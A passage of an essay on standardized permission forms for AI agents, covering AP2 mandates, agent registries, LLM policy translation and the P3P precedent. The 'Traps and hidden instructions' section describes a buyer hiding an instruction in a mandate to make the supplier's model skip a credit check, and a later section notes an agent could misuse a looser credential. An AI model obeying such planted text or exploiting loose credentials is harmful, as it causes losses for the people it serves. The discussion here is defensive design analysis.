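The missing payee is a weakness in the form itself, because a blank in an AP2 mandate means no limit. On the standard power of attorney form, by contrast, leaving a dangerous power blank withholds it. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface point out a missing payee limit and reject it unless the user has explicitly agreed to it. The standard could require the same for every important blank, though the owner would have to answer more questions.

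The researchers scored severity as if the operator had no defences, and they ran the attacks on a system they had built themselves. The study shows that these attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a careful company.

### How much use do these forms get?

Reliable adoption figures are scarce. In an August 2026 paper, Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2. According to its documentation, AP2 will become critical "in the near future", when users delegate purchases to agents. The large share of agent orders that Forter saw going through ordinary store pages also suggests that signed permissions are still uncommon.

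Payment systems so far provide better evidence about whether companies can write standard forms than about whether strangers save money by using them. Nobody has published a comparison of refusals, disputes or fraud between agents with mandates and those without.

### Why did payments come first?

A payment involves very few actions. Someone pays, and may later cancel or get a refund. Two mandates are therefore enough for AP2, while more than a million tools are available to agents in general.

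Money also makes limits easy to compare. A wallet can check a $1,400 charge against a $1,500 limit whether the charge is for cake boxes or a hotel room. AP2's weakest form for the bakery is the one that describes goods, which have no common unit.

The most important reason may be that card payments already connect strangers through contracts. The supplier has never met the bakery, but it has an agreement with a payment processor, the bakery has one with its bank, and both sides accept the card network's rules. Those rules help determine who bears the loss when a customer disputes a charge. AP2 only supplies evidence for the dispute and leaves the decision to the network. Without a network, the same evidence would still be useful in court, but suing over a $1,400 order of boxes is rarely worthwhile.

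Card companies also have experience setting standards and testing against them. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful once broad aims are turned into technical requirements, common tests and evidence. EMVCo already recognizes laboratories and approves cards and terminals. A shared set of tests should catch AP2's error over cents and dollars.

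Few other tasks meet all these conditions. An insurer can limit its agent to settlements of $5,000, but deciding whether the policy covers a burst pipe takes judgment. Permission to share medical records has no unit like the dollar, and a refund doesn't undo a disclosure. Signing up for a service can mean accepting pages of terms that differ between companies. Bank transfers are a closer match, because they have amounts, payees and institutions with shared rules, though a mistaken transfer may be harder to reverse than a card payment. Hotel and airline bookings might come next, since dates and prices are easy to compare and many bookings already pass through large intermediaries.

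### Several sets of standard forms

Standard forms save less if there are several standards. The AP2 documentation warns that merchants would face high costs to build and maintain connections to separate systems, and that small businesses would struggle most. Google has an interest in that argument, but the arithmetic supports it. If one set of forms costs a supplier $50 to support, four sets cost $200, and most of that money pays for new ways to receive limits the supplier could already read.

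New standards keep appearing. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) names eight companies behind one released in October, including Shopify, Walmart and Stripe, which already backs ACP. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single standard to win, because probably none will.

AP2 lets a shop hand its checks to a payment processor, which can take on much of the work. Companies are also trying to make the schemes work together. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes one such effort among payment companies, and *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes another among AI developers.

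Converting a permission from one scheme to another is safe only if the second can express every limit in the first. A processor could turn an AP2 mandate for one $1,400 order into a payment token with a $1,400 maximum. It could convert a $5,000 budget covering several orders only if the other scheme, or the processor itself, kept the running total. Otherwise, the processor would have to refuse the order or ask the owner.

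## Do registries and AI readers make a fixed list unnecessary?

The payment standards leave out limits that some principals want, such as the bakery's "packaging only". They wouldn't have to if principals could write whatever limits they liked and third parties could easily find and understand them. In 1982 the legal scholar Richard Epstein argued for this kind of freedom in land law. He wanted to abolish the restrictions on servitudes, which are rights and duties attached to land, such as a right of way or a promise not to build. As Merrill and Smith describe his argument, landowners could create any servitude they wanted if they recorded it publicly. Buyers would look it up, and courts would only have to work out what the parties meant and fill any gaps.

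Epstein also responded to the concern about later buyers, arguing that an owner who puts a foolish restriction on her land bears the loss herself because the land loses value at once.

Merrill and Smith reply that a buyer who finds a record still has to understand it. Searches of land registers can be long and prone to error. Even in ordinary contracts, people sometimes keep a clause simple so that the other side needn't check it for hidden traps. As with the Monday watch, the fall in price doesn't reflect the extra checking by people who buy from other owners.

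### How a register changes the best number of forms

In Merrill and Smith's model, a register lowers the measurement cost of every form, so the best list gets longer.

In the invented example from property law, the list stopped at three forms because a fourth would have removed $50 of frustration and added $60 of measurement cost. If a register halves all measurement costs, the fourth form adds only $30 and becomes worthwhile. A fifth would still not be worthwhile, because it would remove $20 of frustration and add $45 of measurement cost. To justify it, the register would have to cut measurement costs by more than 78%.

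Merrill and Smith find this pattern in the law of secured loans, which relaxed its strict limits on types of security once lenders could file public notices. Reformers in nineteenth-century England saw a shorter list and compulsory registration as alternative ways to make land easier to sell, but thought they might also work together.

Theriault rejects the prediction in *The Numerus Clausus, Human Capital and the Optimality of Satisficing*. On this view, the law prefers simple rights to exclude others over detailed rules about use because people have limited understanding and motivation when they make deals. Making notice easier doesn't change that. The objection has some force for the bakery, because its owner has to understand what she signs even if the supplier's software can read it well.

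### A public register of what agents may do

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a registry for AI agents. The agents would act through a new kind of company, an "A-corp", which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The registry would record each A-corp, its owners, its agents' public keys and what each key authorizes its agent to do. For example, an agent might be allowed to deal in one class of asset but not another, commit the company to at most $10,000, and act only until a certain date.

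If the bakery had an A-corp, the supplier would check the $1,400 order like this:

1. The agent sends the order, signed with its private key.
2. The supplier's software finds the matching public key in the register and tests the signature.
3. It reads the permissions that the register currently attaches to that key.
4. It accepts the order if the permissions cover it. Otherwise the check fails, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit.

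Arbel and colleagues expect a lookup to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Nobody has built the register, but they point out that browsers already verify websites' identities in a similar way billions of times a day.

The main advantage they claim over ordinary agency law is that the supplier no longer depends on facts it can't see, such as a private instruction. The owner could also withdraw authority simply by changing one entry, which every supplier would see. And the supplier would know whom to hold responsible, because the law would treat any action authorized by a valid key as the A-corp's, even if the A-corp gave the key to the wrong agent. But the entry wouldn't show whether the A-corp had $1,400 to pay with.

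Software can compare all the limits in the proposal's examples, so the proposal already assumes some standard fields. If owners could fill an entry with free text, the supplier would learn in a fraction of a second that the bakery allows "packaging", but would still have to decide whether that includes a label printer. The register also couldn't enforce the $5,000 weekly limit unless every supplier reported the bakery's orders.

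### Privacy, upkeep and who must register

Arbel and colleagues propose normally hiding the owner's identity from the supplier. They compare this to a card payment, where the shop sees that the card is valid, and the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless a legal order requires disclosure.

The permissions may be more sensitive than the name. A supplier that can see a $2,000 ceiling knows how far it can raise its price, so AP2 lets the owner show the price limit only to her wallet. Even if a register answered only yes or no, a supplier could work out the limit by asking about several amounts. The register's operator could also see who deals with whom. South and colleagues raise a concern that companies that run website logins could similarly track an agent across many services.

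The register would be harder to keep up to date than a land register. A house may be sold once a decade, whereas Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and finishes in twenty minutes. Each copy gets its own token granting a limited permission, such as spending up to $100. If every token needed a public entry, the register would change constantly. If tokens stayed off the register, suppliers would have to check them separately, as they do with capability tokens now. And if the bakery dismissed an agent but forgot to update the entry, it would have to pay for whatever the agent ordered next.

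Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to register their agents voluntarily. Someone whose property a drone damages never had a chance to ask for its credentials. Some agents will lie about who they represent, some businesses prefer anonymous customers, and others would rather not ask for credentials. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require agents that take economically significant actions to be registered, and businesses to verify them. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm an agent caused.

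A business can verify an agent only if it knows it is dealing with one, and it may not know this if the agent uses an ordinary store page. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a lighter version for high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, but that would probably not cover cake boxes. Foreign suppliers would need their governments to recognize the bakery's registration.

### If software can read anything

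AI could also make unusual permissions easier to read. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could, at very low cost, do much of the work that makes markets expensive to use, including writing contracts and monitoring compliance. If so, a supplier might not need standard forms.

Reading permissions with AI is already cheap. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes permissions in the policy language Cedar and corrects its own mistakes. When the system was given a formal statement of what each policy should allow, computing cost about two to four cents per task. In the earlier example, 500 suppliers each had to interpret the wording of 1,000 businesses. At four cents each, those 500,000 interpretations would cost $20,000, or $40 per supplier.

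But measurement cost also includes the cost of mistakes. Suppose a model misreads 4% of permissions, and one misreading in ten leaves the supplier unpaid for boxes that cost it $1,200. The average loss is $4.80 an order, or 120 times the cost of reading, so accuracy matters far more than price.

In the translation process that South and colleagues propose, the language model doesn't enforce anything itself:

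1. The user writes something like "read and write the project Alpha folders, but not the financial ones".
2. The model finds the folders that match and writes a formal rule that allows some and forbids others.
3. The user reviews the rule and corrects it.
4. Ordinary software enforces the rule.

They warn that users may miss subtle errors, especially in long rules, and that a correct rule can become outdated as folders and tasks change. Still, the person checking the translation knows what she meant, whereas a supplier translating the bakery's text on arrival would have to guess.

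### How accurate are the translations?

Models do well with short, explicit rules. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 450 requests like those people send to a computer help desk. Accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9%. The best model, GPT-4.1, made no mistakes when a request stated every detail and got 94.7% right when it only implied what the person needed. GPT-4.1 is now old, so current models may do better.

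In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tested their system on 714 sentences from documents such as software requirements. It captured the meaning of 95.7% of them using models that ran on a single local server.

Accuracy drops sharply when several rules interact. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked leading models to turn 375 complex requirements into Cedar policies in one attempt. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid code 97.9% of the time, but only 33.6% of its policies were fully correct. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid code every time and got 30.7% fully correct. Both passed roughly 70% of the individual checks, so many of the wrong policies were partly right.

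One of their examples lets finance managers pay only approved invoices, and only during business hours. Managers on the company's own network can also pay unapproved invoices, but the time limit still applies. A programmer might write the network exception as a separate rule, which looks sensible but lets a manager on that network make payments at midnight.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) reports other errors that are easy to overlook. A model may drop a condition such as "for their team", or turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. On 372 statements, a single prompt produced a correct policy 15.3% of the time. Splitting the work into steps and testing the results raised this to 50.3%. The standard was strict, since a policy also failed if it broke coding style rules.

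In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) separately tested an earlier version of their tool, which wrongly refused requests more often than it wrongly allowed them. Its policies passed 98.9% of the tests for requests they should deny, but only 82.2% of those for requests they should allow. The tool also generated the tests, so the tests may contain the same mistakes as the policies.

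*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds the same gap between correct form and correct meaning. It lists proving a translation correct as an unsolved problem.

Review catches many errors, but not all of them. Vatsa and colleagues raised the share of correct policies from 66% to 89% on 200 cases by having a person or another model approve each small piece of the meaning before the system wrote the policy. In most of the remaining errors, the approved description allowed something it shouldn't have. Habib and colleagues had their system turn each rule back into English and asked a model whether the result meant the same as the original sentence. The check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

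The bakery's permission is short, so a model would probably translate it with accuracy near the top of this range. But in the system that scored 95.7%, the model filled in a fixed template instead of writing policies freely. The template recorded who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and on what condition, and ordinary software did the rest. Habib and colleagues got good results from free wording by converting it into something close to a standard form.

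Their template names things without defining them. Even if it accurately recorded "packaging", the supplier wouldn't know whether to sell the agent a label printer.

### Two readers, two meanings

The bakery's model might report to the owner that her wording excludes label printers, while the supplier's model interprets it as including them. Wessner and colleagues show how this can happen. They gave two of their best models two versions of one request, a hundred times each. In both versions, a lab technician needed to reach a server from his own computer.

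| Wording | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3.5:122b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names the technician and asks for access "from his PC" | 99% correct | 20% correct, and usually chose the wrong service |
| Says that he wants to deploy programs he wrote on his PC | 38% correct, and usually omitted the restriction to his own computer | 78% correct |

Even one system can give different answers to the same text. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a 2026 paper, researchers produced ten translations of an airline's policy, and only three got perfect scores when agents used them on test tasks. Some translations missed a customer's reason for cancelling because of how the customer phrased it.

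Suppliers could use two models and ask a person whenever the models disagreed. Wessner and colleagues think combining models could improve accuracy, since their two made different mistakes. But some sentences have two meanings, and a better model can't settle what the writer never decided. Vatsa and colleagues describe a music app where band members may download tracks and "the producer may also download any track". This probably means that any producer may download tracks, but it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may.

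A standard form with a number in it mostly avoids this problem because, once both sides agree on details such as tax, they use ordinary software to make the same comparison.

### Traps and hidden instructions

Free text also makes it easier for dishonest people to hide loopholes. A buyer could authorize an agent to order boxes "at prices consistent with prevailing market conditions", then reject the order if prices fell before delivery. A model might translate that sentence perfectly and still miss the loophole. Merrill and Smith's point about simple clauses applies here, because a supplier has less to inspect in a field that accepts only a date or an amount.

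Text can also contain instructions for the model that reads it. South and colleagues warn that an attacker could use them to make a model create or accept a broader permission than the user intended. For example, a dishonest buyer might hide a sentence in its mandate telling the supplier's model to skip the credit check. If that model can also approve orders, the supplier might ship goods that the buyer never intended to pay for.

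Using a model is less dangerous when it doesn't make the decision. In the design by Wessner and colleagues, the model can only propose an access rule in a fixed format, and the people responsible for the affected systems must approve it. An attacker might still get the model to propose a harmful rule, but can't make it do anything the format doesn't allow.

### Who pays for a misreading?

Suppose the supplier's model classifies a $900 label printer as "packaging". The printer arrives and the bakery refuses to pay. The owner never approved the purchase, but the supplier tried honestly to follow what she wrote.

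Existing law on electronic contracts helps only a little. South and colleagues discuss the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and one ignores it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. But the bakery and the supplier are strangers who haven't agreed on one.

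One solution is for the supplier to show the bakery how it interprets the permission before accepting the order. South and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its permissions in English. The accounting agent replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent approves this version, and both sides keep a record.

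The supplier could likewise reply that it takes "packaging" to mean boxes, bags, ribbon and printed labels. If the bakery approved that list, it would have little reason to complain about an order for ribbon. The agent's approval would be less reassuring than the owner's, since the agent might be trying to buy more than she allowed. But asking the owner about every new supplier would make having an agent much less convenient.

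If the bakery hasn't approved any interpretation and chose its own wording when a clear standard form was available, it seems fairest for the bakery to bear the loss from a reasonable misreading. That would also encourage principals to use the standard forms without banning other wording. When no standard form fits, the case for making the bakery bear the loss is weaker, because the supplier could have refused the order.

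### Keeping the unusual terms inside

Trusts suggest how to combine free wording with standard forms. A grandfather can leave a house to a trustee with pages of instructions about which grandchild may live there and when to sell, but a buyer normally deals only with the trustee. If the trustee sells too early, the family can sue the trustee, while a buyer who paid for the house and had no reason to suspect a problem can generally keep it.

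The bakery's owner could write to her agent as freely as the grandfather wrote to his trustee. A model would turn her instructions into a standard permission, filling in the dollar limits and the end date, and she would check it before signing. The supplier would see only the form. Models are most reliable at this kind of task, where they have a fixed template to fill in and someone who knows what the words should mean can check the result.

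The "packaging only" rule would stay in the owner's private instructions. If the agent bought a $1,900 espresso machine, the supplier would get its money and the bakery would bear the loss. The form would cap that loss at $2,000 an order and, if some system kept the running total, $5,000 a week. The bakery could reduce the risk by having its own software compare each order with the owner's instructions before releasing a credential, much as the person server does in Hardt's AAuth. That software might also misread "packaging", but the supplier wouldn't have to pay for the mistake.

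Unlike a trustee, an AI agent has no money to repay the owner. Running it through an A-corp wouldn't help much, because the bakery would own the A-corp and would in effect be suing itself. An outside company that runs the agent and promises to compensate the owner if the agent breaks her instructions would be closer to a trustee. The owner's free-text instructions would then be part of a contract between two parties who have dealt with each other before and can agree on what the text means.

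This arrangement works for the bakery because it can put a price on its agent's mistakes. But some limits have to reach the outsider. If a patient lets an insurer's agent see only the records about her knee injury, the hospital has to know that limit and apply it before releasing anything. If no standard form covers it, the hospital could list the records it plans to send and ask her to approve them. That would be too much trouble for a box of ribbon, but it is worth a few minutes when nobody can undo the disclosure.

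## Who should write the list, and how should it change?

Even if the bakery's owner keeps her unusual instructions private, someone has to decide which blanks appear on the form that suppliers see, and whether "amount" includes tax. A legislature could do it, as American states did with the power of attorney form. A standards body, where companies and engineers agree on technical rules, could also do it. A company that many shops already depend on could impose its own list. Or principals and suppliers might settle on the same few terms without anyone in charge, because familiar terms get more orders accepted.

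### Legislatures and courts

For property, Merrill and Smith compare legislatures with courts and prefer legislatures, mainly because outsiders can learn about a new statute more cheaply than about a new line of cases. They give six reasons:

- A statute has one text, usually a short one, while a judge-made rule may emerge from several decisions full of qualifications.
- It applies throughout the state or country from the start.
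- It can settle together who may hold a right, how long it lasts and what happens if someone violates it. A court decides only the dispute in front of it.
- It is expensive to change, so it changes less often.
- It normally applies only to the future, while a court ruling can upset existing arrangements.
- It can make up for losses. When American states abolished dower, a widow's right to use a third of her husband's land for life, they typically gave surviving spouses outright ownership of a share of the estate instead.

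The argument against courts also applies to agents. If judges had to define "packaging", one case might decide whether label printers count, and another, years later in a different state, might decide whether ribbon does. Programmers would have to turn each ruling into software.

The argument for legislatures applies less well to permission forms, because most of these advantages come from publishing one complete text in advance. A standards body can do that too, although it can't make anyone use the text.

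Merrill and Smith concede that legislatures are slow and open to lobbying, but they argue that American legislatures did abolish most obsolete property forms, and that a new form doesn't itself give anyone money. A law that permits condominiums helps a developer only if the developer builds some and finds buyers. That argument is weaker for permission forms. If a law made one company's form compulsory, that company would gain at once, because its rivals would have to rewrite their software. Speed also matters more for permission forms. A standards body could fix AP2's confusion between dollars and cents with a small correction, but a legislature might need a whole session.

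### Would standard forms spread by themselves?

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful as more people use it, as telephones do. If permission forms have a network effect, principals will choose the popular ones without a rule requiring them to.

Merrill and Smith agree that network effects push most people towards standard forms, but they argue that a few odd rights are enough to make buyers doubt all the others, as in the Monday watch example. They call this network confusion. Governments sometimes require a common language where one person who doesn't speak it could cause serious harm. For example, US law requires a ship operating in American waters to have a licensed officer on the bridge who clearly understands English.

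Confusion is less of a problem for the box supplier, whose software can refuse any term it doesn't know. The danger is a familiar term with an unusual meaning, such as an `amount` that leaves out tax. So someone has to control what the names on the list mean, even if using the list is optional.

A private body could write the list. Merrill and Smith give four reasons to doubt that private bodies could standardize property, but agents' credentials differ from property on most of these points.

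| Objection to private standards for property | Does it apply to agents' permissions? |
| --- | --- |
| Each owner gains too little to pay for a standard | Less so, because checkout companies and card networks handle orders for thousands of shops |
| Somebody must stop people from misusing the standard's name | Yes |
| Most possessions have nowhere to put a mark showing which standard applies | No, a credential can name its vocabulary and version |
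| Outsiders must work out which private system a right belongs to | Partly, because software can read the name instantly but suppliers must pay to support each system |

They also observe that governments have supplied the basic forms of property almost everywhere. That is weak evidence that governments should write the list for software, since private bodies wrote most of the internet's technical standards.

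### Forms that begin as custom

Letting custom add to the list is a middle course between planning every form and allowing any form. Chang and Smith (2015), in *Numerus Clausus Principle, Property Customs, and the Emergence of New Property Forms*, argue that a list only legislatures can extend may be too short, especially in countries whose civil codes started with few property forms. South Korea has also let custom create property rights since 1958, and Taiwan has since 2009. Once an arrangement is widely used, a court decides whether it should bind outsiders.

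Their main example is Taiwan's illegal buildings. Since the 1950s, people there have put up many buildings without permits, and at the end of 2013 about 590,000 illegal buildings and extensions were awaiting demolition. Owners can't register these buildings, and under the civil code ownership of a building passes only through registration. People bought and sold them anyway. The Supreme Court held that a buyer doesn't become the owner but does acquire a "right of de facto disposal", which appears nowhere in the code.

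Chang and Smith think the court could do this because outsiders had cheap ways to check the right. A locked door shows who controls a building, and the tax office kept its own record of these buildings and issued certificates. They expect courts to accept a custom more readily when:

1. it binds a few identifiable people and not the whole world;
2. it requires no more knowledge than its audience already has, or a court can simplify it until that is true;
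3. it resembles something people already know;
4. it solves an important problem.

The second condition reflects a tradeoff in all communication. People who share a background can pack a lot of meaning into a few words, but strangers need plainer, more explicit wording. In American mining camps, a miner could work a "spot" without interference from other miners. Everyone in the camp knew roughly how big a spot was, but outsiders didn't. When courts adopted the custom, they replaced the spot with the marked boundary of the miner's claim.

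A term like "packaging" could go through the same process. Box suppliers and their regular customers might use it loosely for a year or two. If it proved popular, a standards body could replace the loose meaning with a list of product codes that a florist's software could also check. The body would have evidence of demand before asking thousands of suppliers to pay for the form.

An open list may not grow much. Spain and Scotland don't formally limit the kinds of property right, yet according to Chang and Smith neither has recognized a new one since 1840. South Africa lets people register new kinds that pass tests set by its courts, and the number there hasn't increased much either. If agents' permissions followed this pattern, a standards body could safely accept proposals from anyone. But inventing a term in software is much easier than getting a land registrar to accept a new right, so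 the comparison may be too optimistic.

### What the standards bodies have adopted

Several bodies are working on authority for agents, but much of what circulates under their names is only a proposal. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that discussion by an IETF working group doesn't make a draft a standard. A file name beginning `draft-ietf-` means that a working group has adopted the document, while the file name of an individual's draft normally includes the author's name. Even an adopted draft may change a lot or never be finished.

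The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Body | Adopted or published | Proposals received or discussed | Does this work define what agents may do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IETF's OAuth group | OAuth, RAR and token exchange | Rosenberg and White's AAuth, and a new way to tie tokens to keys | No, RAR provides a format but leaves the terms to services |
| IETF's workload-identity group (WIMSE) | A draft called AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Other drafts on identifying software | Mainly concerned with identity |
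| OpenID Foundation | OpenID Connect, with a few standard scopes for personal details | Hardt's AAuth, as an input to its work | Only for access to those details |
| Decentralized Identity Foundation | No list of permissions | Working drafts that describe the problems of delegated authority | No |
| FIDO Alliance | No finished standard for agents' payments | AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Yes, for purchases and payments |

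Much of the effort goes into protecting tokens. The OAuth group's meeting on 14 September, for example, was about how to stop a thief from using a stolen one. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. The proposal would make the software also sign each request with its own key. This would protect the bakery's credential from thieves, but the supplier still wouldn't know what "packaging" means.

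Flanagan's guide to the competing proposals separates the agent's mission and limits from its identity, the evidence for a decision and the policy for making it. Of these, a list of forms would standardize only the mission and limits. Outside payments, none of the bodies in the table has adopted a general list of such forms.

Researchers disagree about how urgent this is. Wei and Xiong think that delegation mainly lacks a shared vocabulary. Surapani and colleagues, in a September 2026 review, say the main gaps are limits on totals and enforcement at the moment an agent acts. For the bakery, these views differ less than they seem to, because a supplier can't enforce a weekly limit it doesn't understand, and even a well-defined limit is useless if nobody keeps the total.

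### P3P, a fixed vocabulary that failed

The web has already tried a fixed vocabulary for statements between strangers. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let a website describe in standard terms what it did with visitors' data, so that a browser could compare the description with each visitor's settings. This was attractive because reading the privacy policy of every site one visits, even once a year, would take an estimated 244 hours (Cranor, 2012, *Necessary But Not Sufficient*). Cranor helped write P3P, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, published in 2002 after five years of work.

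A site could publish a full policy as a structured file. It could also send a compact policy, written in short codes, along with a cookie (a small piece of data stored in a visitor's browser, often to recognize the visitor later). `TEL` meant that the site used data for telemarketing, and `PHY` meant that it collected details such as a postal address or phone number.

Microsoft gave sites a strong reason to send these codes. Starting with version 6, its Internet Explorer browser by default rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, unless they came with an acceptable compact policy. For its cookies to work, such a company had to send codes the browser would accept, whether or not they were true.

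Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, used software to check compact policies from 33,139 web addresses for codes that didn't exist, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other. An address could have more than one of these faults.

| Finding | Share of addresses |
| --- | --- |
| At least one detectable error | 33.7% |
| Required codes missing | 19.3% |
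| Codes that don't exist | 11.6% |
| A stated purpose of contacting people, but no contact details collected | 11.8% |
| No full policy, although P3P required one | 79% |

The error rate falls to 23.7% if each domain counts once, because a few hosting companies repeated the same mistake across many sites. One of them, Tripod, accounted for 23% of the faulty policies. But the software could find only errors in the codes themselves, so a site with an error-free policy counted as correct even if it did something else with the data.

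Some errors were typing mistakes, but many weren't. Internet Explorer searched for combinations of codes that it treated as unsatisfactory, but it ignored codes it didn't recognize and didn't check whether the required ones were present. Amazon's entire policy was the made-up code `AMZN`, and Facebook's in 2009 was `HONK`. Google later sent an English sentence that began "This is not a P3P policy!", which the browser accepted as a policy, as Cranor describes in a blog post. The default filter would have objected to only 381 of the policies that Leon and colleagues collected.

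Web developers also copied policies from each other. Microsoft's own support site recommended an invalid policy, `CAO PSA OUR`, to fix a technical problem, and 2,756 of the addresses used it. Another 4,360 used a policy from a technology blog. That policy had no detectable errors, but when Leon and colleagues checked 30 of those sites by hand, half had no readable privacy policy and the other half had one that didn't match the codes. Certification didn't prevent errors either. Of 391 sites with both compact policies and a seal from the privacy-certification company TRUSTe, 134 had errors in their codes.

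P3P declined partly because Firefox, Safari and Chrome never built it in. The W3C's working group closed in 2006, before finishing version 1.1, because too few companies took part. Microsoft removed support from Internet Explorer 11 with Windows 10, according to webhint's *No P3P headers*, and the W3C retired the unfinished version in 2018.

Lack of enforcement made things worse. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was a statement consumers could rely on. The US Federal Trade Commission appeared to have the power to punish false policies, but by 2010 it hadn't brought a case over a machine-readable one. Cranor later wrote that no regulator had announced an investigation, and that some companies defended evading the browser's filter by saying P3P was dead. In her view, a standard needs a reward for using it and a penalty for abusing it, because a bigger reward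 also makes cheating more attractive.

One clear benefit of the fixed vocabulary was that it let four researchers use a program to find more than 11,000 faulty statements, which nobody could have done with ordinary privacy policies. Finding them changed little because the sites that made them faced no penalty.

### What would a false statement cost an agent's user or a supplier?

The bakery has less reason to lie than those websites had, because its owner risks her own money if she signs a permission that is too broad. Agent companies and suppliers have weaker reasons to be careful. An agent company wants its customers' orders to go through, so its developers may copy whichever broad permission every supplier accepts, just as web developers copied `CAO PSA OUR`. A supplier that wants to sell a label printer can list it as packaging.

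Strict software would stop some of this. Leon and colleagues expected sites to correct their policies if Internet Explorer rejected faulty ones, though they thought some sites might switch to errors harder to detect. A supplier that refuses malformed permissions gives agent companies a similar reason to get the format right.

Software can't tell that a well-formed statement is false, so whoever is responsible for a false one has to lose money or access. A supplier that deliberately miscategorized the printer could have to take it back and refund the bakery. An agent company that routinely asked for more authority than its users wanted could lose its certification. Card networks can impose such penalties by contract. Elsewhere, legislators could attach consequences to a standards body's definitions without writing the definitions. Requiring people to publish statements isn't enough. World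 Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* discusses a 2002 American law that required federal agencies to post machine-readable privacy policies, but P3P failed despite that law.

### Changing the list without breaking it

A permission list has to change while thousands of suppliers are using it, and they won't all update their software on the same day.

*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006) kept the meaning of every existing term and added new ones only as optional extensions. Software written for version 1.0 could skip the extensions and still read the rest of a policy correctly, except for some definitions of data types.

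Old software can safely skip an extra description, but not a new constraint such as "no plastic". A list therefore needs to mark which additions old software may ignore. The certificates that identify websites to browsers already have such a marking. If a certificate contains an unfamiliar extension marked "critical", the software must reject the certificate.

The safest rule is never to change what an existing term means. Suppose the standards body discovers that suppliers disagree about whether `amount` includes tax. If it announces that `amount` now includes tax, suppliers that have updated will read the same credential differently from those that haven't. It should instead create a new term, `amount_with_tax`, and retire the old one. If credentials last at most 90 days and issuers stop using `amount` after 31 August, the last credential that contains it expires on 29 November, and suppliers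 can then delete the old term.

During the changeover, the bakery's agent may need one credential that includes "no plastic" for suppliers that have updated, and another that leaves it out for everyone else. But the agent could then avoid the restriction by using the looser credential with any supplier. The owner could reduce this risk by giving the looser credential a lower spending limit or naming the suppliers that may accept it.

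A public registry could accept new terms from anyone who supplied a unique name, the kind of rules Madhira already asks for, and example orders with the correct answers. Each entry would show whether the term was experimental, standard or retired. Registration would prevent two groups from using the same name for different things, but it wouldn't oblige any supplier to support the term.

Trade groups could then publish sector profiles, which are lists of the terms that everyone in a trade should support. A packaging profile might contain the general terms for money and dates plus a set of product categories.

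Internet engineers used to begin the names of experimental terms with `X-`, but some became so common that nobody could rename them without breaking existing software. In 2012 the IETF advised against using the prefix for new names. A registry can avoid the problem by letting a term keep its name when it becomes standard. But if the standards body tightens the definition at that point, as courts did with the miners' "spot", the term needs a new name, because otherwise the meaning of old credentials would change.

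### Whose forms get onto the list?

The organization that publishes a list may not control it. The W3C defined P3P, but Internet Explorer's filter determined which policies worked in practice. Similarly, if most agents came to use one wallet, the limits that wallet could read would effectively become the list. The company that owned the wallet would have little reason to add a form that mainly helped a competitor's customers.

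Companies can also block a form from inside a standards body. Merrill and Smith cite *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, a 1988 US Supreme Court case about plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe in its model electrical code. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that the steel company in the case could be liable under antitrust law. But the decision came eight years after the vote, and that would be a very long time for a company to wait for approval of a permission form.

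The list can be biased without anyone intending it. P3P's early designers wanted browsers to negotiate with websites over privacy. According to Cranor, the working group dropped the feature largely because it was complicated and industry wasn't interested, though there were also doubts about whether negotiation would help consumers. Companies that send engineers to meetings tend to get the features they are willing to build. Bakeries and most box suppliers won't send anyone, so a form for "packaging only" may have no one to argue for it.

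Once a form is widespread, replacing it is expensive, even if everyone agrees that it is poor. If 10,000 suppliers each spent $50 to support a form, supporting a replacement at the same price would cost them another $500,000 in total. The first forms on the list will therefore stay in use longer than their quality justifies, which is a good reason to test them with small suppliers before making them standard.

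Free software and public test cases would help small firms more than a vote would, because they make a form cheaper to support and let a supplier confirm that its software gives the right answers. A government agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could maintain the tests without deciding which forms each trade needs. The registry could also publish how often agents use each experimental term and how often suppliers refuse it. A trade group not represented at the meetings could then cite the number of orders its members were losing.
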